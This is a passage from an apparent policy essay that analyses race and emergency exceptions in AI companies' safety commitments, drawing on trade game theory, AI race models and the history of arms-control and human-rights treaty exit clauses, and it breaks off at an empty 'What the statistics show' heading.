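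The trade record fits the claim about cost. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that used the main escape clause owed its trading partners compensation or faced retaliation. Countries used the clause 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but they used antidumping duties, a cheaper way to block imports, more than 2,000 times from 1970. When governments set up the WTO, they tried to encourage countries to use the escape clause again by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of its use.

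Flexibility also seems to attract members to an agreement. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that states with a domestic antidumping system were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. They corrected for the fact that states planning to join are more likely to set up such a system. But antidumping is one of the less burdensome exceptions to use, so this is better evidence that exceptions help people agree than that exceptions need to be burdensome.

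### A cost that separates honest claims from false ones

A government may use Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause for any reason if it accepts the penalty. But exceptions to AI safety commitments are supposed to apply only when a specific event has happened, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has.

In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) modeled a version of this problem in which each government knows how much political pressure it is under, but its partner does not. The agreement sets one tariff ceiling for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. If governments can use the higher ceiling without penalty, they will always say that times are exceptional, and the lower ceiling will have no effect. Bagwell and Staiger considered three ways to discourage this. A government that uses the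 higher ceiling could be required to set its tariff exactly at that ceiling, even if it would prefer a lower one, to compensate its partner, or to wait before using the higher ceiling again. The WTO has a waiting rule of this kind.

A simple condition gives how much a company must lose by using the exception. Let *g* be what the company gains from falsely claiming an emergency, *L* what it loses by holding back in a true emergency, and *k* what it loses by using the exception.

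- With no emergency, a false claim brings the company *g* − *k*. It stays honest if this is negative, so *k* must be greater than *g*.
- In a true emergency, the company loses *L* if it holds back and *k* if it uses the exception. It uses the exception only if *k* is less than *L*.

The cost therefore separates honest claims from false ones only when

*g* < *k* < *L*.

Tarn, the invented company from the first section, might gain $200 million by releasing a model early on a false claim and lose $2 billion by holding back in a true emergency. Charging Tarn $500 million to use the exception would then make a false claim unprofitable while leaving the exception worth using in a true emergency. The charge could be a fine, or an outside audit and a delay to Tarn's next release that together cost it the same amount.

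If *g* is at least as large as *L*, no cost will work. This is a serious problem for race exceptions, because early release may earn a company about as much when its rival is careful as when its rival is careless. Emergency exceptions have a different problem. *L* includes only the company's own losses, but most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people. If a rival's runaway system is attacking hospitals and Tarn would lose only $100 million by standing aside, a $500 million cost would discourage a rescue that everyone wants.

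A penalty for claims that later prove false can help with both problems. Suppose every claim costs a company $100 million, and an investigator fines the company another $1 billion if it finds the claim was false. If the investigator catches 60% of false claims and wrongly condemns 10% of true ones, a false claim costs $700 million on average and a true one $200 million. The exception could then separate true claims from false ones even if a false claim would gain the company $500 million and holding back in a true emergency would cost it only $400 million.

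A company can also escape a voluntary framework by rewriting it. If rewriting it costs Tarn only $100 million in embarrassment, Tarn will never pay $500 million to use the exception. It will rewrite the promise whenever it wants the $200 million, whether or not there is an emergency. Countries similarly turned from the escape clause to antidumping duties. A strict exception therefore needs a framework that is at least as hard to change as the exception is to use.

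### Illustration 1: how often an alarm is right

The discussion so far has assumed that Tarn knows whether there is an emergency. But companies also make honest mistakes about this, and if true emergencies are rare, most alarms may be false.

Suppose Tarn carries out 1,000 reviews to see whether its exception applies. Of these, 10% involve a true emergency, which Tarn detects 90% of the time. When there is no emergency, Tarn raises a false alarm 20% of the time.

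| | Number of reviews | Tarn uses the exception |
|---|---|---|
| True emergency | 100 | 90 |
| No emergency | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 |

Only 90 of the 270 uses are justified, or one in three, although Tarn was honest every time.

Catching every true emergency would raise the justified share of Tarn's uses of the exception only to 36%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 67%. Tarn could also keep the 20% rate and require a second reviewer, with the same error rates as the first, to agree. If the two reviewers erred independently, 81 true emergencies and 36 false alarms would pass both, so 69% of uses would be justified, but Tarn would miss 19 emergencies instead of 10. Real reviewers would probably do worse, since they may rely on the same rumours about a rival.

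The cost of using the exception affects how sure a company needs to be. If the chance of a true emergency is *p*, using the exception is worth *pL* + (1 − *p*)*g* to Tarn on average, so Tarn will use it when

*p* > (*k* − *g*) / (*L* − *g*).

With the original figures and a cost of $500 million, Tarn will act if it thinks the chance of an emergency is more than one in six, so a single alarm is enough. At a cost of $1.1 billion, it will act only if it thinks the chance is more than one in two, so it will wait for the second reviewer. Both costs satisfy *g* < *k* < *L*, but the higher one also discourages Tarn from acting on weak evidence.

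### Illustration 2: false alarms at two companies

Suppose Tarn and a rival, Alder, have both promised to hold back unless the other races. Each reviews the other six times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each review. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across the twelve reviews is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

With five companies making six reviews each, it would be about 79%. With two companies and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would be about 11%.

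One error may be enough to end both companies' restraint. If one company, Tarn, wrongly decides that its rival Alder is racing and lowers its own safeguards, Alder will correctly find at its next review that Tarn has lowered them. Alder can then justifiably lower its own. Unless the exceptions expire or the companies have some way to correct the first mistake, neither has a reason to restore its safeguards.

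### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race shows where this kind of mutual adjustment can lead, although it has no exception clause. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, always wins.

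The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach these levels gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. A loose race exception would permit every cut.

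The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two are equal when

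*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the one whose own success its carelessness would ruin.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. With enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

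| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

When *μ* is low, cutting safety is a good way to win, and the race is very dangerous. Capability matters more when *μ* is high. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but the middle row is an exception. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with *μ* at 10 a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

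In this model, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its safety whenever the second team is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

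This is awkward for race exceptions, because a company has to watch its rivals closely to use one properly. But the finding depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled two states and replaced that assumption with a measure of how decisive a small lead is. If one state's score is half a point higher, it wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time when it is 10. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the danger of states learning that they are close.

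The 2013 model therefore doesn't show that AI companies should hide their progress. It does give a reason to be careful with an exception that depends on how close a rival is, since safety cuts are worst in both models when the race is close. A distant rival may also be a poor excuse for using an exception. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a laggard with low capability uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

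### When the threat to race helps

In the 2013 model, each team makes one choice and cannot respond to what it later sees. Real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. This matters because a promise to hold back only while others do is also a threat to speed up if they don't, and that threat may be the reason the others hold back.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that raise the risk of a disaster as they advance. Each can stop at any time but can't restart. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly, the first to stop falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, so a disaster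 is certain.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks the other may well be a "crazy type" that never stops, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race forever. At this level of trust, faster news about whether the other firm has stopped can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Even faster news removes this problem.

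Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then let firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the firms race.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
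- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Pacing works only if each firm expects the other to respond to its restraint. In one of the paper's examples, a leader faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, if it slows down until the rival catches up.

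One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to pace as long as the other does and race forever if it doesn't. This strategy closely resembles a race exception. If a firm instead promised unconditionally to pace, a rival that cared only about profit could race without triggering retaliation. A race exception may therefore strengthen restraint, provided that the companies are already holding back and the exception applies only when a rival starts racing. An exception that applies because some rival is always racing has no such effect.

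The threatened response also has to come soon after the cheating. If firms can hide new models before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that at some intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough. When the danger is high, pacing can survive any delay, but with a delay, racing is always an equilibrium too.

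Their firms get information about each other late, but it is always accurate. The companies in Illustration 2 could get false information. If they threatened to race forever after the first sign of cheating, there would be a 46% chance of a mistake ending their restraint within twelve reviews. Rosendorff and Milner's approach, which allows a limited departure at a cost and then a return to the agreement, would handle errors much better but deter cheating less.

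Greater danger may not make firms more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains so much that players go ahead for fear of coming second, however large the shared catastrophe would be. In a race like that, few players would agree to hold back on the condition that others do too.

### The least careful outsider

When more than two companies are competing, a race exception needs a limit on how far a company may lower its safeguards. One option, which OpenAI has adopted, is to require the company to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to.

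In this example, each company's safeguards have a score from 0 to 10. Tarn, Alder and a third company, Fenn, all have the exception and start at 8. Moss, which has promised nothing, releases a comparable model with safeguards at 2.

Without the condition, Tarn could respond to Moss by dropping to 1, and Alder could then cite Tarn to justify dropping to 0. The companies would undercut one another, and Moss would soon be more careful than Tarn and Alder.

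If companies move in whole steps, the condition lets Tarn drop only to 3. If Alder cites Tarn's move, it has to stay above 3, but it can cite Moss instead and drop to 3, and so can Fenn. All three have then fallen from 8 to 3 without breaking their promises. If Moss later drops to 0, they can drop to 1.

The condition therefore stops the companies from undercutting one another but lets them all fall to just above the least careful outsider. It also gets weaker as the number of outsiders grows. If each outsider's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the lowest score among *m* outsiders averages 10/(*m* + 1), which is 5 with one outsider, 2 with four and 1 with nine.

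Tarn might reply that anyone who wanted to misuse a model could use Moss's anyway. That argument from marginal risk does not cover the danger of models escaping human control, because each company adds to that danger.

A company could keep the condition and add a fixed minimum, such as never going below 6. It could also narrow the list of rivals that count, so that a developer with few users does not set the standard for everyone. Either change would probably do more than requiring a larger margin over Moss, because a company that had to stay three points above Moss could still fall to 5, and to 3 if Moss dropped to 0.

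### What the models leave out

None of the race models covers a true emergency exception. In these models, cutting safety or racing ahead never prevents a disaster, so they can't show whether a company should use an unsafe AI model to stop a worse one.

The trade models assume that a party can break a promise for a while and then return to it with little lasting harm, as when a government raises a tariff and later lowers it. The assumption fails when someone steals model weights, because the company can't recall them, and a large penalty for using an exception would not undo the theft.

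All the models treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker with fixed goals. In a real company, safety staff may resign over a decision that investors welcome, and the people who decide to use an exception may not be the ones who suffer the consequences. The models also reduce safeguards or progress to a single number, although real safeguards differ in kind and companies often can't see which ones their rivals have.

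In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Their model has no regulator because they wanted to know when firms could slow down without one.

In that model, safety research also advances at the same rate no matter who leads, so the model provides no evidence for or against the argument that a careful company should stay among the leaders to do safety research.

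## How arms-control exit clauses have been worded and used

Governments have written exceptions into arms-control treaties for nearly a century, and the way they have used them is some of the best evidence of how such exceptions work in practice. Two types are common. An escalator clause lets a party stay in the treaty but exceed a limit when a state outside the treaty exceeds it. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully, usually after giving notice and a reason.

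### The London naval treaties

The closest precedent for a race exception is the escalator clause, which the main naval powers put into treaties they signed in London in 1930 and 1936.

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan capped the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these caps, so each of the three risked falling behind a navy not bound by them. Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) let a party raise its own cap if new construction by an outside power affected its security "in the opinion of that Party". It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, but it did not have to wait. The others could then make a proportionate increase.

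Britain invoked Article 21 in 1936, a few months before the treaty expired, to keep some old destroyers that would put it over its cap. It had first hoped to settle the matter by friendly negotiation, but Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, preferred that it invoke the article formally, and he reserved the right to match the increase.

Britain gave notice in July that it would keep 40,000 tons of destroyers above its limit of 150,000. Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, a newspaper report from that September, says the United States then "very reluctantly" decided to keep 40,000 extra tons too. Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so a proportionate increase was about 28,000. Japan did not have enough old destroyers to fill this, so it proposed to keep about 11,000 tons of them and make up most of the rest with nearly 16,000 tons of submarines.

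Article 21 allowed matching increases only in the category that the first party had raised, and Britain had raised destroyers. Robert Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported that British officials were not very alarmed by the old submarines. But Washington wanted Japan to invoke the article on its own account. The American officials Turner and Dooman recorded in a memorandum of their meeting with a Japanese diplomat that, if Japan did so, the United States would not question its right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines. Japan's stated reason was "the requirements of national defense in the present international situation". It did not name any outside state's ships, although the article applied only when an outside state was building them.

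One government's exception had therefore led to two more within about seven weeks, and the third government used its exception for a different kind of ship. Little harm came of this, since the ships were old and the caps were about to lapse. But the naval powers had agreed that each government was the sole judge of its own case, and nobody tested the reasons any of them gave. The International Court of Justice later held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of its own case.

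### How the battleship limit rose in 1938

Britain, the United States and France signed the second treaty in March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the negotiations. It limited the size of each ship instead of the total tonnage. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 14 inches. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, has separate exceptions for different events:

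- **Guns.** The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to an earlier naval treaty, such as Japan, had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937.
- **Cruisers.** A party could resume building large cruisers if any state's cruiser construction affected its security, in its own opinion.
- **War.** A party at war could suspend any or all of its obligations.
- **Oversized ships.** Under Article 25, parties could exceed most of the limits if an outside state authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the main ones.
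- **Anything else.** Under Article 26, a party could change its building programme for the current year if some other change affected its security.

The gun exception was the easiest to apply, because it depended only on whether Japan and the other states had agreed by a set date. Japan had not, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

Article 25 was more demanding than the 1930 clause. A party had to tell the others "precisely the nature and extent" of what it wanted to do, and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep any departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every party could exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, unless they had agreed otherwise. Article 25 also required a factual trigger, an oversized ship, but each party could judge for itself how far to depart from the limits.

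By early 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building such ships. According to an essay on NavWeaps, the US naval attaché in Tokyo had reported in January that two battleships of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons" were under construction. On February 5 the British, American and French ambassadors delivered notes in Tokyo asking about Japan's plans (Papers Past, *Text of Notes*). Japan refused the request a week later, calling it unfair because it implied that Japan was violating treaties it had never signed. Japan offered talks on limiting the total size of navies instead (Papers Past, *Naval Building*).

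The governments now had to decide whether they could use Article 25 without proof. The American chargé d'affaires, Herschel Johnson, reported that a French diplomat in London had said France had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building oversized ships. In a telegram of March 8, Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that the trigger had been met, so using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". He thought Article 26 would be legally safer, but its wording let a party change only its yearly programme, and the United States wanted bigger ships.

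Hull soon agreed to use Article 25 and suggested a way around the problem. He proposed telling the other governments that Japan's refusal to give information left no alternative but to accept the reports. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* summarises the notes that Britain and the United States published on April 1. In them, Britain took the same line, treating the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them.

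France declined to invoke the clause unless another European power went above 35,000 tons. Germany had already done so with its new battleship *Bismarck*, which it declared as a 35,000-ton ship but which displaced over 41,000 tons. France and Britain were watching for a breach in Asia and missed this one.

The consultations then helped persuade the United States, which had wanted no upper limit, to accept one. Joseph Kennedy, who had replaced Bingham as ambassador, reported in April that British officials thought any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The French feared that without one, European navies would start building larger ships of other kinds too. In May, Hull agreed to a limit of 45,000 tons, "the lowest figure we could accept", and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. In a later telegram, the State Department attributed this change of mind largely to the British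 arguments.

Britain, France and the United States signed the new limit on June 30. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the limit was higher than Britain had wanted (Hansard, 1938). He said Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for now and hoped other European navies would do the same. Italy joined the agreement in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

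The suspicion was correct. According to Navypedia's *Yamato battleships*, Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced 63,200 tonnes, about 78% above the old limit and 38% above the new one. Foreign attachés in Tokyo had mostly guessed 45,000 tons. NavWeaps notes that US naval intelligence still listed the ship at 40,000 tons in August 1944 and was wrong about its guns for years. So the parties used the exception for a reason that turned out to be true, but their evidence was weak and their response bore little relation to what Japan was building.

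Their inference from Japan's silence is harder to judge. A state that has signed nothing does not owe anyone its building plans, and Japanese naval circles said a weaker navy needed secrecy, which would explain the silence without any cheating. An AI developer trailing its rivals could say the same. But if silence counted for nothing, a non-signatory could keep the clause from ever applying by hiding its ships. The drafters could have avoided the argument by listing a refusal to answer as a trigger and permitting a smaller response to it than to a proven breach.

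Japanese naval circles also warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships if its rivals did. Japan was already building them, but the warning shows how each side could present its own building as a response to the other's.

The clause had no provision for restoring the old limits. Once the three months had passed, the parties could exceed those limits until the treaty expired in 1942, even if Japan had scrapped the *Yamato*. The treaty did not last that long. Britain announced that it was suspending its obligations on September 3, 1939, the day it declared war on Germany, according to a letter from the U.S. State Department (1939).

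### The "supreme interests" clause

Article 29 of the 1936 treaty declared that none of the treaty's provisions should be a precedent for any future treaty, and later drafters mostly did not copy them. The best-known nuclear treaties let a state withdraw, but did not let it exceed a limit while remaining a party.

The standard wording of arms-control exit clauses comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The text published by Britain's foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1964), lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests".

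The clause began as something closer to a race exception. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the later Non-Proliferation Treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, trace its history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The first British and American draft of the test ban listed specific grounds for leaving, including another party's violation and nuclear tests by an outside state, if they might endanger a party's security. The drafters had in mind China, which was expected to test soon and not expected to join. American negotiators also needed an exit to win votes in the Senate.

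The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could leave a treaty that threatened its supreme interests, but he did not want the text to hint at China, which was outside the treaty. The negotiators therefore replaced a fairly precise trigger for withdrawal with a vague one, "extraordinary events". They also dropped a proposed right to call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

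The withdrawal clause helped get the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty through the Senate. In October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, China tested its first nuclear weapon, the event the clause's supporters had worried about. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union withdrew. Both could still test underground, and China was far behind them.

The withdrawal clause varied slightly between treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The 1997 landmine ban (the Ottawa Convention) still required a withdrawing state to explain its reasons, but no longer required extraordinary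 events.

| Treaty | What the state must decide | Notice | Who receives it | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | 3 months | All other parties | No |
| NPT, 1968 | The same | 3 months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Yes |
| ABM, 1972 | The same | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| INF, 1987 | The same | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
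| Landmine ban, 1997 | Nothing specific | 6 months, or until the end of a war | All other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | Yes, in full |

In the first four, the state that wants to leave "decides" whether the events are grave enough. People disagree about how much discretion this word gives the state. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the American law professor Kirgis (2003) argued that withdrawal under the NPT does not depend on whether a state's allegations are objectively true. International law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty assigns nobody to check. Bunn and Timerbaev replied in effect that the drafters must have wanted someone to check, because the drafters had added the Security Council and written-reasons requirements to the earlier wording. Egypt's delegate also said at the time that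 leaving should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power".

Both views may be right. The Council can treat a withdrawal as a threat to peace whether or not it was lawful, and written reasons give it something to judge. But it needs the agreement of all five permanent members, and they have their own interests in the decision.

### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, and North Korea would not let them visit two waste sites. According to the International Peace Institute (2010), the agency then demanded a "special inspection", a power it had never used before. On March 12, 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

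North Korea justified its withdrawal by citing Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and by claiming that the inspectors were not impartial. The exercise had taken place many times before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, so Bunn and Timerbaev saw nothing extraordinary or nuclear about it. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, later described Team Spirit as practice for nuclear war, which would at least have tied it to the treaty's subject.

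Russia, Britain and the United States, the three governments that look after the treaty, responded within three weeks. In a joint statement, they questioned whether North Korea's reasons for leaving were "extraordinary events relating to the subject matter of the Treaty" (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*). The Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, because China would not support compelling it to stay, and North Korea refused to admit them.

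Talks with the United States went better. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect. In a statement in IAEA records, it called the suspension provisional and dependent on the talks continuing. The notice period had served its purpose by giving other governments time to make an offer. In 1994 the two countries agreed to freeze North Korea's plutonium production.

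The agreement broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. It reasoned that 89 days of its notice had already run in 1993, so only one day remained. It now complained of American hostility and a planned pre-emptive attack, neither of which it had cited in 1993. Bunn and Timerbaev argued that if North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice, it was limited to the reasons it gave then.

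PBS (2003) reported that North Korea called its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "self-defense" and said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

No state had left the NPT in the 33 years before North Korea announced its withdrawal, as the UN Secretary-General noted in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2003). Other governments never settled whether North Korea had left. Three months after the announcement, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because it had not followed the withdrawal procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). Kirgis thought that failing to give proper notice did not necessarily invalidate the withdrawal, though a state harmed by it might in theory claim reparation. The Security Council imposed sanctions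 only after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, when it also demanded that the country retract its withdrawal.

Article X does not stop a state from relying on an emergency it helped to create, as the rule that defeated Hungary's plea over the Danube dams does. Such a rule would have been useful in North Korea's case, because North Korea set off the dispute with the inspectors by hiding plutonium, then cited the dispute as a reason to leave. Article X also lets a state that leaves keep whatever it gained as a member, including nuclear technology that other countries supplied for peaceful use.

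### The United States leaves two missile treaties

On December 13, 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He did not accuse Russia of anything in the notice, but cited the spread of long-range missiles and the states and groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, some of which had shown they were willing to attack the United States.

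Vladimir Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. Thirty-two members of the US House of Representatives sued President George W. Bush for withdrawing without the consent of Congress, and a court dismissed the case.

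The dangers that Bush described were real but mostly distant. The United States did not place its first long-range interceptors in Alaska until 2004, and North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017. Hungary lost its case over the Danube partly because a peril has to exist at the time, not merely be possible. By contrast, the "supreme interests" clause depends only on what the state decides, so a trend that might become dangerous in fifteen years can qualify as an extraordinary event today.

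The INF Treaty ended differently, because the United States accused Russia of cheating. In 2014 it said publicly for the first time that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this, and later said that the missile, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire forbidden missiles. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. The following February it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia responded by suspending its own obligations.

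NATO backed the American finding, but no neutral body ruled on either accusation. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the two sides no longer had an agreed way to examine each other's missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. It used the same type of launcher that Russia had complained about.

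China was another reason for the withdrawal. President Donald Trump and his national security adviser, John Bolton, had both objected that China could build missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. An escalator clause might have allowed some American missiles in Asia while the ban continued in Europe. The treaty had no such clause, so the United States could lawfully respond to China's missiles with its own only by withdrawing, which ended the limits everywhere.

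Russia then promised not to deploy missiles of this type in any region until American ones appeared there. Western governments put little trust in the promise because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025, it declared that it no longer felt bound by its promise, citing American deployments.

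### Leaving the landmine ban

Parties to the landmine ban promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, but they can withdraw for any reason on six months' notice, provided they explain it. Russia, China and the United States have never joined.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland followed, and all five parliaments voted to withdraw. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. The UN Secretary-General and campaigners against mines objected that the departures weakened a rule that protects civilians, especially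 in wartime.

The withdrawals were in effect a race exception, since the five governments did not want to do without a weapon that Russia would use against them. But Russia had never been bound by the treaty, and the five had joined anyway, Finland and Poland as recently as 2012. Their estimate of the danger changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A company that promises restraint while a reckless rival is already in the market may likewise come to see that rival as more dangerous, even if the rival's safeguards stay the same.

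Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines, while it was at war with Russia. Under Article 20, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Russia had laid mines across much of Ukraine, and the United States had agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines. In July 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention, citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Other parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension.

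They have the better legal argument. The drafters expected that states at war would want to use mines and wrote the rule for that situation, so it is hard to argue that the war was an unforeseen change. But the rule is also hard to defend to a country under invasion, because it binds the victim and not the attacker. Russia had similarly suspended New START in 2023, although that treaty, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also had no provision for suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but its objection had no more effect than theirs. If a treaty blocks one way out, a determined government may claim another that the text does not provide.

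Unlike the landmine ban, the naval treaty of 1936 let a party suspend its promises in wartime. The difference makes sense because the two treaties protect different people. Limits on battleships protected the signatories from one another, and lost much of their point once the signatories were fighting. The landmine ban protects farmers and children, who need it most during and after a war. Many AI safeguards are more like the landmine ban because they protect the public from a developer's own model. The public needs that protection no less when a rival becomes careless.

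### Emergencies in human-rights treaties

Human-rights treaties take a third approach, derogation, which lets a state suspend some duties in an emergency while remaining a party and keeping the rest. The main example is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966). The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must proclaim it officially. The government may then restrict rights such as free movement or assembly, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and without discriminating solely on grounds such as race or religion. It must immediately tell the other parties which duties it has suspended and why, and tell them when it ends the suspension.

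No emergency permits a government to torture people, enslave them, kill them arbitrarily or punish them for acts that were legal at the time. The drafters ruled out emergency exceptions to some bans because governments are most tempted to break them in a crisis. They ruled out exceptions to others, such as the ban on imprisoning people for debt, because breaking them could never help.

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, outsiders also judge whether an emergency exists. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, they suspended many rights and claimed to be preventing a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights examined the evidence and concluded in 1969 that no such emergency had existed and that the regime had tortured prisoners. Greece responded by leaving the convention and returned in 1974 after the regime fell.

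The independent review exposed Greece's claim of emergency as false but could not stop Greece from leaving. The Covenant is stricter because it has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed. North Korea therefore remains bound by the Covenant, and other states keep the right to complain about violations, but the government still does not comply, and its treatment of its own people is among the worst in the world.

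### What the statistics show

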